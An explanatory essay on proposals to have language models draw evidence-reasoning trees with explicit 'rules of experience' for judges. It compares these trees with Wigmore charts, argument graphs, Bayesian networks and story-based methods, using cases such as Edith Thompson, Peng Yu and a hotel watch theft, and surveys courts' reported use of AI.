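# Showing the intermediate findings and the experience behind AI-assisted judicial reasoning

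## The proposal and the courtroom task it addresses

AI-assisted judicial reasoning is the use of artificial intelligence to help judges analyse evidence and write the reasons for their decisions. Newer systems use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to instructions. A judge can give such a program the case file and ask for a summary of the evidence, a list of the disputed points or a draft judgment. The draft may read well but rest on an unstated step that the judge would reject if it were written out.

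In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), from Beijing Jiaotong University and the technology company Tencent, proposed making those steps visible in a tree diagram. The evidence is at the bottom, the conclusions drawn from it are above, and the fact that decides the case is at the top. Each step has a note stating the everyday experience that justifies it. The group argues that the display reminds judges what they are relying on and so reduces personal bias, which is the influence of anything the law says should not count, such as dislike of a party.

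### Finding the facts and applying the law

A court that tries a case does two jobs. Fact-finding means deciding from the evidence what happened. Applying the law means deciding which legal rule covers those facts and what follows from it. Shen and colleagues call fact-finding "law reasoning", which is confusing at first because fact-finding involves little law.

In an invented case, a hotel guest reports that a gold watch has vanished from her room, and the police charge the maid who cleans that floor. The parties present three items of evidence to the judge. The guest testifies that she left the watch on the bedside table at noon and found it gone at two. The electronic lock's log shows that the maid's key card opened the door at half past twelve. A pawnbroker's ledger shows that a woman pawned a gold watch that evening and signed with the maid's surname.

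None of these items is a statement that the maid stole the watch. The judge first infers intermediate findings from the evidence: that the maid was in the room while the watch was there, and that the maid pawned it the same day. She uses these to decide whether the maid stole the watch, which is the ultimate fact and decides the case if the prosecution proves it. In the literature, an intermediate finding is called an "interim probandum" and the ultimate fact is called the "ultimate probandum". The judge turns to the law only after settling these facts, and asks whether the taking meets the statutory definition of theft and what sentence she may pass.

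Each step up from the evidence depends on a general belief about how people or things usually behave, which the evidence itself does not contain. Such a belief is a rule of experience. Shen and colleagues call it "experience", and scholars of evidence law call it a "generalisation". To infer from the lock's log that the maid was present, the judge has to believe that hotel staff generally use their own key cards. To connect the ledger to the maid, she has to believe that people who pawn goods sign their own names. The belief about key cards looks safe enough, but the belief about signatures is doubtful for people who pawn stolen goods.

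A finished judgment may leave out the intermediate findings and the experience behind them. The judge might write that the log and the ledger prove the theft, then go straight to the sentence. A reader who suspects a legal mistake can check the judgment against the statute, but one who suspects a factual mistake has to guess which belief connected the ledger to the maid, because the judge may not have written it down and perhaps never noticed it. Another judge who simply thinks that hotel maids steal could write the same judgment.

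Missing evidence is harder still to spot. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that when lawyers draft documents with AI, a reader can check a false citation against a legal database, but nothing in the document points to an omitted material fact, so the reader can find it only by redoing the work. The same is true of a judgment, whoever drafted it.

Shen and colleagues motivate their proposal with two real cases. In *Rex v. Bywaters and Thompson*, an English murder case, Frederick Bywaters killed the husband of his lover, Edith Thompson, and both were hanged on 9 January 1923. People still dispute whether she had incited him. By Shen and colleagues' account, there was no direct evidence that she had, and the court inferred her guilt from the couple's letters and meetings by relying on the belief that the older partner tends to dominate. Some commentators believe instead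 that an older woman takes on a mother's role and is less inclined to dominate, and they reach the opposite finding from the same evidence. Neither belief is much of a guide to what one particular woman did. In the other case, from Nanjing, Shen and colleagues report that a judge held Peng Yu responsible for the fall of a stranger he had helped, reasoning that only the person who caused the fall would help.

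From these cases they infer that wrongful judgments "often" come from misused experience. Two notorious examples cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show that a rule of experience can decide a case, and that people who agree on every item of evidence can still disagree about the ultimate fact.

### The stated aims

In the proposed tree for the hotel case, the pawnbroker's ledger would be at the bottom, with a link from it to the finding that the maid pawned the watch. The link would be labeled "people who pawn goods sign their own names". With this belief written out, the judge could ask herself whether she accepts it. If she did not, she might ask the pawnbroker to identify the customer, or drop the finding.

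Shen and colleagues describe this mechanism in less detail. In their conclusion, they call the display "a helpful reminder to the judge" of the experience used at each step. They say this reminder reduces the risk of personal bias and makes both the reasoning and the final judgment more accurate, but they give no psychological explanation of why it should.

In their introduction, they also hope that making the details of fact-finding visible to the public will open judges' work to "social supervision", prevent prejudice and strengthen trust in the courts. Public scrutiny can begin after the decision, but it needs a record that the parties and outsiders can read. A reminder to the judge can appear on a screen that nobody else sees, though it helps only if it reaches her before she has made up her mind. A court could therefore adopt the tree for one of these purposes without serving the other.

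Shen and colleagues describe their methods as a way to assist judges and support the public, and add that working out a clear process for determining facts does not mean they encourage the use of language models for final decisions. The judge therefore still reads the tree and decides, and much of the argument depends on how she behaves.

### Five premises

The step from "display the reasoning" to "less bias and more accountability" is a long one. It takes five premises, and Shen and colleagues do not separate them:

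1. A tree of evidence, intermediate findings and rules of experience can represent the reasoning by which a court finds facts.
2. A language model can build the correct tree for a given case.
3. The tree shows what the system relied on in producing its output.
4. Judges will read the tree and use it.
5. Using it lowers personal bias and makes someone answerable for the decision.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The judge might disbelieve the hotel guest because of how she answered under cross-examination. If the tree has no place for that impression, it misses part of the reasoning, even if a careful person draws it. Or the format may be adequate but the model may fill it in badly, by linking the ledger to the wrong finding or by adding a rule of experience that the step does not need.

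A tree can also be a sensible argument but a wrong account of what happened inside the system. The model might cite the lock's log and the ledger when it was a remark in the file about the maid's nationality that had shifted its output towards guilt. Researchers would call such a tree plausible if readers find it convincing, but not faithful, because it doesn't describe what produced the output. The proposal is ambiguous on another point, because it refers to the experience that the *judge* relied on. A tree that a model builds from the case papers is at best one route from the evidence to the ultimate fact, and the judge may have taken a different route or may not yet have taken any.

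The remaining premises concern people. A busy judge may glance at the tree diagram and sign. A judge who studies it may find the rule that hotel staff are often tempted by guests' valuables and accept it because she already believes it, so the diagram confirms her bias. Accountability is a relation in which a decision-maker must explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A diagram could help in such a relation, but it cannot create one if the parties never see the diagram or have nobody to complain to.

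Of the five, Shen and colleagues tested only whether a model can build the tree. They gave models written descriptions of Chinese cases and scored the results against reference trees that law students had made by correcting machine-generated drafts. No experiment showed a tree to a judge or compared decisions made with and without one, so the claim about personal bias is an untested hypothesis. Shen and colleagues list "imperceptible bias" and the interpretability of AI among the problems for future work.

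### How far courts already use AI

Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have gone further with AI than those in most places. They introduced a system built on language models in June 2024 and published a white paper on it in September 2026. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026) reported on the white paper for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. By 31 August 2026, the system had assisted with more than 700,000 cases and helped draft 678,000 documents, and it covered over 90 percent of case types across civil, administrative and criminal litigation.

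The average Shenzhen judge closed 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The white paper credits AI for the rise, along with changes in case management, more specialised trial teams and efforts to motivate staff, and nobody has separated their effects. The baseline is also uncertain. These figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, but China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) put the usual load at nearly 600 a year. The two sources may count cases differently.

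Whatever its cause, the workload limits how much time a judge has to check a tree. At 744 cases a year, a judge finishes about three every working day. The trees in Shen and colleagues' test set contain on average 39 pieces of evidence and more than 40 rules of experience, and a judge who wanted to weigh every rule would have to do so for about three cases a day.

Shenzhen's system is also involved in fact-finding. China Daily described it as analysing the facts of a case, generating reasoning for the judgment and comparing statements during the trial so that judges can notice inconsistencies. In one case it identified discrepancies between loan agreements, which led the judge to investigate further. 吴 reports that, formally, judges alone decide the facts, the law and the outcome, and the system drafts from their decisions. Still, a program that sorts the evidence and points out contradictions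 has some influence on which intermediate findings a judge considers.

The Shenzhen court announced in 2026 that the system would go to courts in dozens more cities, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That September, 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported trial use at only 23 courts in 11 provinces. Reported use of AI in general is much wider. *AI for China's Courts*, by Sprick, a scholar of Chinese law at the University of Cologne, cites a 2023 report that 98 percent of Chinese courts used generative AI, though this figure doesn't show how many judges use the tools or for what. Sprick worries less about full automation than about AI subtly influencing judges' reasoning, especially in hard cases, where it is comforting to share responsibility with a machine.

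In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the United States and received 112 replies (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Over 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent never did. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. These judges therefore use AI mainly on the legal side of their work, and document review is the use that comes closest to working with evidence. The response rate was 22.3 percent, and Jaitley and colleagues warn that judges with a particular interest in AI may be overrepresented, or that those who would rather not admit to using it may be missing.

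Like Shen and colleagues, official policy tends to distinguish between helping a judge and replacing one. In October 2026, the judges of England and Wales issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits them to adopting AI in support of judicial decisions, with "strict safeguards and robust testing". Williams reports that an advisory committee of the New York state courts has concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should validate the output independently. Williams objects that nobody has the evidence this requires, since existing studies do not establish how often legal AI tools fail, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice.

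Brazil's courts use AI widely, but few judges systematically disclose it. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reported in July 2026 that AI was in use in 94 percent of the judiciary. A manual from the Rio de Janeiro judges' school, described in November in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026), allows the use of AI at practically every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the file to the revision of the judgment. National rules require courts to log that use internally but let judges decide whether to mention it in the decision. In December, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported National Council of Justice figures showing that 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose when they have used AI.

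## The reasoning tree and what it can represent

Lawyers have drawn trees of evidence for more than a century. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, published a method for charting every item of evidence in a trial and everything a court might infer from it. He had already written a long treatise on evidence law, which deals mostly with what a court must exclude. Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, suggests that Wigmore then wanted an equally systematic way to study the effect of evidence once a court has admitted it.

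### From Wigmore's chart to the modern tree

A Wigmore chart comes with a numbered list of statements. Each number has a shape on the chart, such as a square for testimony or a circle for most other facts. An upward arrow marks a step in the reasoning, where the lower item supports the upper one. A sideways line leads to an explanation that would weaken the step, and another leads to the reply to that explanation. A doubled arrowhead marks an especially strong step, and a question mark marks an especially weak one.

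One of Wigmore's own charts covers the trial of Umilian for murdering his co-worker Jedrusik. To stop Umilian's wedding, Jedrusik had written to a priest under a false name, saying that Umilian already had a family in the old country. In the chart, the letter supports the finding that Umilian wanted revenge. A sideways line leads to the objection that the wedding went ahead, so his anger would have faded. A line on the other side leads to the reply that the two men still met every day, so the injury must have rankled.

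The method found few users. One student's chart was 37 feet long, and Goodwin received one with 613 numbered statements. In *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022) found no sign that the judges for whom Wigmore designed the method ever relied on it. David Schum, who studied how people reason from evidence, came across Wigmore's book in the late 1960s and began to promote the method. Terence Anderson and William Twining published a textbook with a simpler version in 1991, and Schum joined them for the 2005 edition. Shen and colleagues modelled their tree on that edition.

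Their tree gives a prominent place to rules of experience, which Wigmore mostly left off his charts. He thought they rarely belonged there, because lawyers in court argue straight from one fact to another, and because writing a rule down only moves the question to whether the rule is true. He charted specific doubts instead. Goodwin defends him with an ancient example, a man found with blood on his cloak after a stabbing. The rule "people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings" is hard to assess and probably false. It is more useful to ask whether the man had a nosebleed or had sacrificed a chicken, and then look for evidence on each. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, credits Wigmore with recommending that people record such rules. But Goodwin quotes the passages in which Wigmore argues against recording them, with a narrow exception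 for rules that an expert or other evidence can support.

### The schema

A schema is the fixed list of node and link types that a reasoning tree may contain. The one that Shen and colleagues define has four elements:

- **Evidence (v)** includes documents and testimony. It is always at the leaves of the tree.
- **Findings (f)** come at three levels: intermediate findings, penultimate findings that combine them, and the ultimate fact.
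- **Experience (e)** is the rule of experience that a step relies on.
- **Inference (r)** is the link itself. They write it as r: v → f under e, which means that evidence v supports finding f, given experience e.

The formula mentions only steps that start from evidence, but links in the tree also run from one level of finding to the next. In a criminal case, the penultimate findings are the points the prosecution must prove. Schum explains that the legal definition of the crime fixes these points. For first-degree murder, they are that the victim was killed, that the defendant did it, that he intended to, and that he planned it beforehand. Evidence is relevant if a chain of reasoning connects it to one of these points.

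Shen and colleagues dropped this level from the version they gave to models because its findings were too hard to identify and label. The working version has only intermediate findings and the ultimate fact. It requires rules of experience for the steps from evidence to intermediate findings, but not for the last step to the ultimate fact. None of its sub-tasks requires linking one intermediate finding to another.

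### A tree for a real theft

A French case that Leclerc and colleagues used to train judges shows the effect of these choices. Someone stole a watch worth €30,000 from a hotel room, and the police suspected a 19-year-old chambermaid, whom the researchers call Ms Caro. A camera had filmed her entering the room, and her phone had been used to view web pages showing the same model of watch. She denied the theft, and nobody ever found the watch.

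The police also noticed that her phone held only four text messages, all from after the theft. They concluded that she had tried to hide evidence. The table sets out their reasoning from the bottom up and adds a fourth step to reach the ultimate fact.

| Step | From | To | Rule of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police examination of the phone (evidence) | The phone held four text messages | None needed, because the report states it |
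| 2 | The phone held four text messages | Ms Caro had deleted messages | A 19-year-old uses her phone a lot, so she normally has many messages |
| 3 | Ms Caro had deleted messages | She tried to hide evidence | A theft suspect who erases her messages does so to conceal guilt |
| 4 | She tried to hide evidence | She stole the watch (ultimate fact) | People who hide evidence of a theft usually committed it |

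Only the examination of the phone is evidence. Leclerc and colleagues treat the first finding as following directly from it, and the next two as coming from a subjective process that depends on general beliefs. One could also add a rule to the first step, that police reports describe phones accurately, but few courts would question it. The second and third rules are much easier to doubt, because Ms Caro might have used another app for her messages or deleted them for privacy.

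The full schema has only three levels for these four findings, but it allows links from one level to the next, so it could show that "she tried to hide evidence" depends on "she deleted messages". In the working version, a model would have to attach the police report separately to each of these two findings. The reader would see them side by side, each apparently supported on its own, even though the second fails if the first is wrong.

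### What a plain tree leaves out

Every link in Shen and colleagues' schema means "supports", and all links look alike. The step from the police report to the four messages therefore looks as solid as the step from deleted messages to guilt. Leclerc and colleagues, like Wigmore, mark strength on their charts, with one or two dots for strong belief and one or two question marks for weak belief.

The schema also has no link for evidence against a finding. Ms Caro told the police that she had not deleted her messages. Taken at face value, her denial contradicts the second step. Leclerc and colleagues instead chart it as a further sign that she was covering her tracks, since she also admitted exchanging messages that no longer appeared on the phone. A tree with only supporting links can include her denial as a sign of a cover-up, but not as evidence against the second step.

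Some evidence is about other evidence. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he had looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene. A colleague testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. The colleague's testimony has no direct bearing on whether Sacco fired, but it matters a great deal to whether Pelser saw him. Schum and Kadane classed 231 of their 395 items as evidence of this sort. In their chart, each of these items points to a link rather than a finding, and a plain tree has no natural place for them.

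A plain tree also does not show that two items come from one source. Ms Caro said she had gone into the room to close a window, which investigators thought would take 25 seconds. A police summary of the corridor camera's recordings put her in the room for two minutes, but a detailed log of the same recordings put her there for 18 seconds. Even if the two documents had agreed, they would have been only one observation.

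Finally, somebody else may have taken the watch. Leclerc and colleagues charted strong evidence that another person could have done so, including the hotel manager's statement and the video recordings. They placed it on the defence side, below the question of whether Ms Caro was guilty. In a tree whose top is the statement "the maid stole the watch", and whose links all mean support, this account has no place. (Leclerc and colleagues also found that a chart does not show when evidence is missing, such as a weapon that nobody recovered.)

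### Three likely steps, one even chance

Strength matters because doubt accumulates along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks it 0.9 probable that the police report is right about the phone. If it is right, she thinks it 0.8 probable that Ms Caro deleted messages, and if she did, 0.7 probable that she meant to hide evidence. The probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

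Every step looks likely, yet the whole chain is about as reliable as a coin toss.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each one is the probability of a finding given everything below it in the chain, not just the item immediately below. If the judge considers only that item, she is assuming that nothing further down would change her estimate.

The result is also the probability that the whole chain holds, which may be lower than the probability of its last finding, because Ms Caro could have tried to hide evidence in some other way. If we assume that she can have deleted messages only if the report is right, the first two steps give a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that she deleted them. If she deleted nothing but there is still a 0.2 chance that she tried to hide evidence some other way, the overall probability that she tried to hide evidence rises to 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.56.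 None of these figures is the probability that she stole the watch, which also depends on the rest of the file.

A different error is to treat several items that support the same finding as independent when they are not. The usual measure of an item's force is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the item if the finding is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the finding is false. Suppose the odds that Ms Caro deleted messages start at 1 to 1, and the file contains two police documents describing a nearly empty phone, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the documents are independent, the judge multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the second document copies the first, it adds nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

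Most overlap is only partial. Another witness in the Sacco case, Wade, said that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. If Pelser was certainly right, Wade adds nothing, because where Sacco is, someone who looks like Sacco is too. Wade's testimony has value only to the extent that Pelser may be wrong. Schum gives formulas for this. Pelser's likelihood ratio is

h / (p(h − f) + f),

where h is the probability that he would report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there, f is the probability that he would report it if Sacco was not there, and p is the probability that Sacco was there if he did not shoot the guard.

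With invented values of 0.8 for h, 0.2 for f and 0.1 for p, Pelser's ratio is about 3.1. If Wade is equally reliable, and the chance that a lookalike was present in Sacco's absence is 0.1, Wade's testimony has a ratio of about 2.5 by itself, but only 1.9 once the court has heard Pelser. Treating the two witnesses as independent gives a combined ratio of 7.8 instead of 5.8.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Schum points out that evidence matching the fatal bullet to Sacco's pistol proves more when there is also evidence that Sacco fired that pistol during the crime. But courts do seem to double-count evidence. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman calls this error "dependence neglect" and says he found it in two Dutch judgments about a killing near the village of Simonshaven.

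*Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) brings together six analyses of that case, including his, to compare ways of reasoning about evidence. A woman died violently while walking with her husband, Ed, who said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. A court convicted Ed. Evidence then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. Nothing tied that man to this death, and the appeal court convicted Ed again.

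### Argument graphs

The alternatives to a plain tree can represent some of what it leaves out, but they are harder to read. In *How much logical structure is helpful in content-based argumentation software*, Colen, Cnossen and Verheij gave 43 people, mostly students without legal training, nine civil cases to solve with one of three diagrams. People with a flat list of the relevant factors made 5.5 legal errors on average, against 3.3 for those whose diagram arranged the factors in a hierarchy. People whose diagram also showed whether factors were joined by "and" or "or" made 3.1, but this further improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups had only 14 or 15 members, and the diagrams showed legal rules, not evidence. Still, the result is a reason to add symbols only when they help the reader.

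An argument graph adds attacks to the tree. Bex (2019), in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion. For example, Ms Caro's statement that she deleted nothing rebuts the finding that she did. An undercutting attack accepts the starting point but gives an exception to the rule that links it to the conclusion. If Ms Caro used another app for her messages, it is still true that the phone held four texts, but the rule about 19-year-olds no longer shows that she deleted any.

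The graph also has a procedure for working out the status of each argument. An argument is justified if nothing attacks it or if every argument attacking it is overruled. It is overruled if a justified argument attacks it. Arguments in an unresolved tie are "defensible". If the police found no other messaging app on the phone, that finding would overrule the objection about the app and restore the step from four messages to deletion, unless the judge also believed Ms Caro's denial.

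Software can use such a graph to show which findings share a source. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool for building arguments with a language model. In a legal scenario from the paper, a lawyer sets aside everything taken from an inspector general's report, and the graph then shows which parts of her argument depended on the report and which still have support without it. Setting aside the examination of Ms Caro's phone in the same way would show how much of the case for concealment came from it.

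The graph does not show degrees of uncertainty, so a tie between two arguments looks the same whether the evidence is evenly balanced or merely thin. Henry Prakken, who applied the method to the Simonshaven case, criticized it for having no systematic account of these degrees and for giving no overview of the case. His analysis ended with a list of the points on which a court would have to choose between conflicting arguments, and did not conclude whether Ed was guilty.

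### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network does provide degrees. Its nodes are variables, such as whether Ms Caro deleted messages, and its arrows show which variables depend directly on others. Each node has a table of probabilities. Software combines the tables using Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis.

In the Caro case, the rule about 19-year-olds becomes a number: the probability that her phone would be nearly empty if she had deleted nothing. Suppose this is 0.05, that the probability of a nearly empty phone if she had deleted messages is 0.6, and that before anyone examined the phone the chance that she had deleted messages was 0.1. The probability of deletion given the nearly empty phone is then

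(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

A nearly empty phone would be less surprising if she mainly used another app. Raising 0.05 to 0.3 to account for this lowers the result to 0.18. The network thus shows how much the result depends on the rule, which a written label does not. The network can also represent the two witnesses against Sacco without counting the same information twice.

Probabilistic reasoning requires numbers. Prakken and colleagues note that courts usually have no data for them, and that people without training find this kind of reasoning difficult and counterintuitive. Schum adds that a crime happens once, so nobody can count how often such events occur. He recommends basing the estimates on evidence about the evidence, such as what Pelser was doing when the shots were fired. But the estimates are still a person's judgment, and they can determine the outcome of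 the case. In one team's network, the probability that Ed was guilty was 74 percent, below the 95 percent that the team took as the threshold for conviction. Dahlman's result also fell below the threshold, but Prakken and colleagues say it might well have passed if he had chosen his starting probability by a method he had helped develop.

The arrows can mislead readers too. *A comparison of graphical methods* (2024), which applies several kinds of diagram to the murder of Meredith Kercher, says the lines on a Wigmore chart connect evidence and conclusions and mark the steps of an argument. The arrows of a Bayesian network often run from cause to effect, so an arrow would go from deleting messages to the empty phone. Schum kept Wigmore's upward direction in his own networks, and colleagues told him his arrows pointed the wrong way.

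### Stories

A third approach starts with what might have happened. Bex defines a story as a chronological and causally coherent sequence of events, and says that a story explains an observation if the observation is part of it. In one story, Ms Caro looked up the watch, took it, and deleted messages that might give her away. This story explains both the web pages and the four texts. In another, someone else with access to the room took the watch, and her phone was nearly empty for an unrelated reason.

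Comparing the two stories shows the gaps in each. A story about a theft normally includes what the thief did with the goods, and the first story has no evidence of this. The second has no named thief and treats the web pages as a coincidence. A plain tree does not show these gaps, because it starts from the evidence in the file and moves towards a single conclusion. Goodwin, who taught Wigmore's method, found that even its charts became unwieldy when the defence was that another person had committed the crime and framed the accused, because the same plot then had to explain away each item of evidence.

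Psychological research that Prakken and colleagues cite suggests that people with a lot of evidence to consider find it easier to build stories than chains of argument. But a good story can be false, so Bex's theory is a hybrid in which arguments from the evidence support or attack the events in each story. His analysis of Simonshaven has three stories: that Ed killed his wife, that the known killer did, or that an unknown robber did. In the trial court's version of the first story, arguments from evidence support the walk, the violent death and the blood on Ed's shoes. No evidence directly supports the central event, that Ed struck and strangled his wife, and his denial contradicts it.

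Bex needed more than 50 arguments to conclude that the story of Ed's guilt was better than the other two. His theory, like Prakken's, has no systematic measure of uncertainty, so a judge can see from it why one story is better than another, but not whether the better story is good enough to convict.

### Judging the case as a whole

The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend a theory, called relative plausibility, that challenges any attempt to build proof link by link. They hold that courts compare the two sides' explanations, each taken as a whole, and ask which is more plausible. On this view, a judge cannot settle how much the four text messages prove and then move on to the next item, because the messages mean little by themselves and more beside the web pages showing the same watch. Goodwin traces the idea that the strength of one item may depend on the rest of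 the case back to the Roman teacher Quintilian.

Bex and Walton (2019), in *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof*, reply that their combination of stories and arguments is compatible with relative plausibility because the court can compare whole stories and use arguments to test their parts. Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that a court can derive a verdict from the links, but the links still show which belief each step relies on.

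Another possible reply is that a tree need only set out the court's justification, however the judge reached her view. Prakken and colleagues similarly limited their comparison to how a court should justify its decision, not how it should think. That is enough for a public record, but Shen and colleagues also want a reminder that changes the judge's mind while she is deciding. A single tree with the prosecution's conclusion at the top is a poor starting point for this, because it gives her nothing to compare it with. She would need at least a second tree, built from the same file, for the account in which Ms Caro is innocent.

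## Rules of experience: the general beliefs that carry each step

Rules of experience are beliefs about how people or things usually behave. Shen and colleagues define "human experience" more loosely, as an understanding of "human behavior, societal norms, and practical reasoning". This definition is too broad because it includes social norms, which concern how people ought to behave. A court deciding whether Ms Caro deleted her messages needs to know what 19-year-olds actually do with their phones.

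### What counts as one

The police report on Ms Caro's phone is evidence because it is about one particular phone. The belief that 19-year-olds usually have many messages is a rule of experience. It is about 19-year-olds in general, and nobody in the case testified to it.

The definition of theft is also general, but it is a legal rule. A legislature made it, so no observation could prove it false, whereas the belief about 19-year-olds could easily turn out to be false.

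A judge must apply a legal presumption even if she has doubts, but she doesn't have to accept a rule of experience that she doesn't believe. For example, many legal systems presume that someone who has been missing for a certain number of years is dead. The judge must then treat the death as proved unless there is evidence against it.

A rule of experience also differs from a judge's private knowledge of the case. Suppose the judge once stayed in Ms Caro's hotel and remembers that the windows stick. This would matter, since Ms Caro said she went into the room to close one. But the parties cannot cross-examine the judge, so the information should come from a witness. Shen and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that people or models "may need personal experiences for reasoning". A judge may have formed a general belief over years of trials, but she should be able to state it so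 that others can check it.

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for a general statement that takes us from a fact to a conclusion. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Whatever supports the warrant is its "backing", here a set of statutes. The word "presumably" is a "qualifier", and an exception, such as Harry having two foreign parents, is a "rebuttal". A rule of experience is a warrant backed by observation instead of a statute.

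The backing can be good or bad. The textbook by Anderson, Schum and Twining, on which the tree is based, sorts generalisations by where they come from. They include scientific findings, general knowledge that almost everyone shares, beliefs drawn from one person's experience, and beliefs that people have never tested, including prejudices. Leclerc and colleagues, citing earlier work by Anderson, also warn that a generalisation on a judge's chart may express only a "simple personal conviction". The tree has one label for all of these, so readers can't use it to tell a finding from forensic chemistry apart from a hunch about chambermaids.

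### What an appeal court can do about a bad rule

Chinese lawyers call these beliefs *jingyan faze* and German lawyers call them *Erfahrungssätze*, both of which mean roughly "rules of experience". Judges in these legal systems are largely free to decide how much each item of evidence is worth, and rules of experience limit that freedom. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on civil evidence, judges in mainland China must use logic and everyday experience when they weigh evidence. A German appeal court that hears only points of law cannot weigh the evidence again, but it can overturn a judgment whose reasoning contradicts an established rule of experience.

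Macau, which has its own legal system within China, has a similar limit. In *上訴案第 1085/2017 號* (2018), the Macau Court of Second Instance explained that it can correct a trial court's fact-finding for breaking the general rules of experience only if the error is obvious. It will not replace the trial judge's view of the evidence with its own, so an appellant who merely sees the evidence differently will lose.

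An appeal of this kind could correct a judge who relied on a belief that almost everyone rejects. It would probably not help where sensible people disagree about the belief. Unless the trial judge writes down the belief she relied on, the appeal court has to guess what it was.

### Edith Thompson and the older woman

Shen and colleagues use the Thompson case to show how a rule of experience fits into their tree. The evidence is Edith Thompson's statement that she wrote to Bywaters and sometimes went out with him without her husband's knowledge. The finding is that she incited Bywaters to murder her husband. The rule connecting them is that older women tend to dominate. Thompson was in her late twenties, and Bywaters was several years younger.

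Even if this rule were true, it would not be enough to conclude that Thompson incited a murder. Secret letters and outings are evidence of an affair, but the court would also have to find that she wanted her husband dead, that she conveyed this to Bywaters and that he acted on it. Her dominance over him is relevant mainly to the last finding. The opposite belief, that an older woman would mother him, is relevant to the same finding. Both beliefs are probably true of some women, and they conflict only if we apply each to older women in general.

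It is also doubtful that this rule decided the case. A jury convicted her, and English juries give no reasons. Shen and colleagues quote no passage in which a judge stated the rule, so it may be a later explanation of the verdict. The jury could also have convicted her on more direct evidence, because some of her letters mentioned poison and broken glass. The prosecution read these passages as part of a plan to kill her husband, and the defence read them as fantasy.

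### Peng Yu and the helpful stranger

In the Nanjing case, 64-year-old Xu Shoulan fell at a bus stop in November 2006. Peng Yu, 26, helped her up and went with her to the hospital. She sued him for knocking her over. He said he had only been helping, but in September 2007 a court ordered him to pay her 45,876 yuan, then about $6,000. According to Shen and colleagues, the judge reasoned that only the person who caused a fall would help the person who fell.

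How strongly Peng's help suggests that he caused the fall depends on how often uninvolved passers-by help. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of people who knock someone over stop to help, and that 20 percent of uninvolved passers-by do. Peng's help is then four times as likely if he caused the fall. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, his help raises the probability that he caused it from 50 to 80 percent. If half of uninvolved passers-by would help, the probability rises only to about 62 percent. Strangers do sometimes help, so their share is above zero. The rule that uninvolved people never help sets it at zero, which wrongly turns helping into proof that he caused the fall.

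Many people in China were furious. Global Voices (2007) collected reactions from Chinese blogs that September, including complaints about the "anti-value logic" of the verdict. It also quoted Lu Yaqian, a newspaper editor, who asked, "What if Peng really did that?"

*New info emerges in good Samaritan case* (An and Cao, 2012) reports what Liu Zhiwei, who headed the Communist Party committee that oversees Nanjing's judicial departments, told the magazine Outlook Weekly more than four years later. Liu said that Peng had admitted to the police that he knocked Xu over, did not deny it at the first part of the trial, and changed his story at the second. The police had lost their written record by the time the court heard the case, but Xu's son produced a photograph of it that he had taken with his phone. According to Shine's *'Good Samaritan' admits he pushed woman*, the two sides settled in March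 2008. Peng agreed to pay 10,000 yuan, both sides withdrew their appeals, and they promised not to disclose the details.

This account is plausible, but it comes from an official with an interest in defending the local courts. Peng refused interviews, and some Chinese news organisations had questioned whether a photograph of a lost document could count as proof. The settlement does not resolve the matter either, because Peng paid less than a quarter of what the court had ordered, and an innocent man might accept such terms to end the case. Huang (2012), in *Nanjing Samaritan confessed to knocking down old lady*, reported Liu's claim that a collision "did happen", but also wrote that the court did not have enough evidence to reconstruct the scene.

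Shen and colleagues call the outcome a miscarriage of justice and blame the wrong rule. The rule was bad, but the finding could still have been true. If Liu is right, the judge reached a true conclusion through a bad argument, and the police record could have supported that conclusion without it. Otherwise, Peng paid for an accident he did not cause. In any tree, a judge who rejects the rule on one link loses one reason for the finding above it, but she still has to check whether the rest of the evidence supports that finding.

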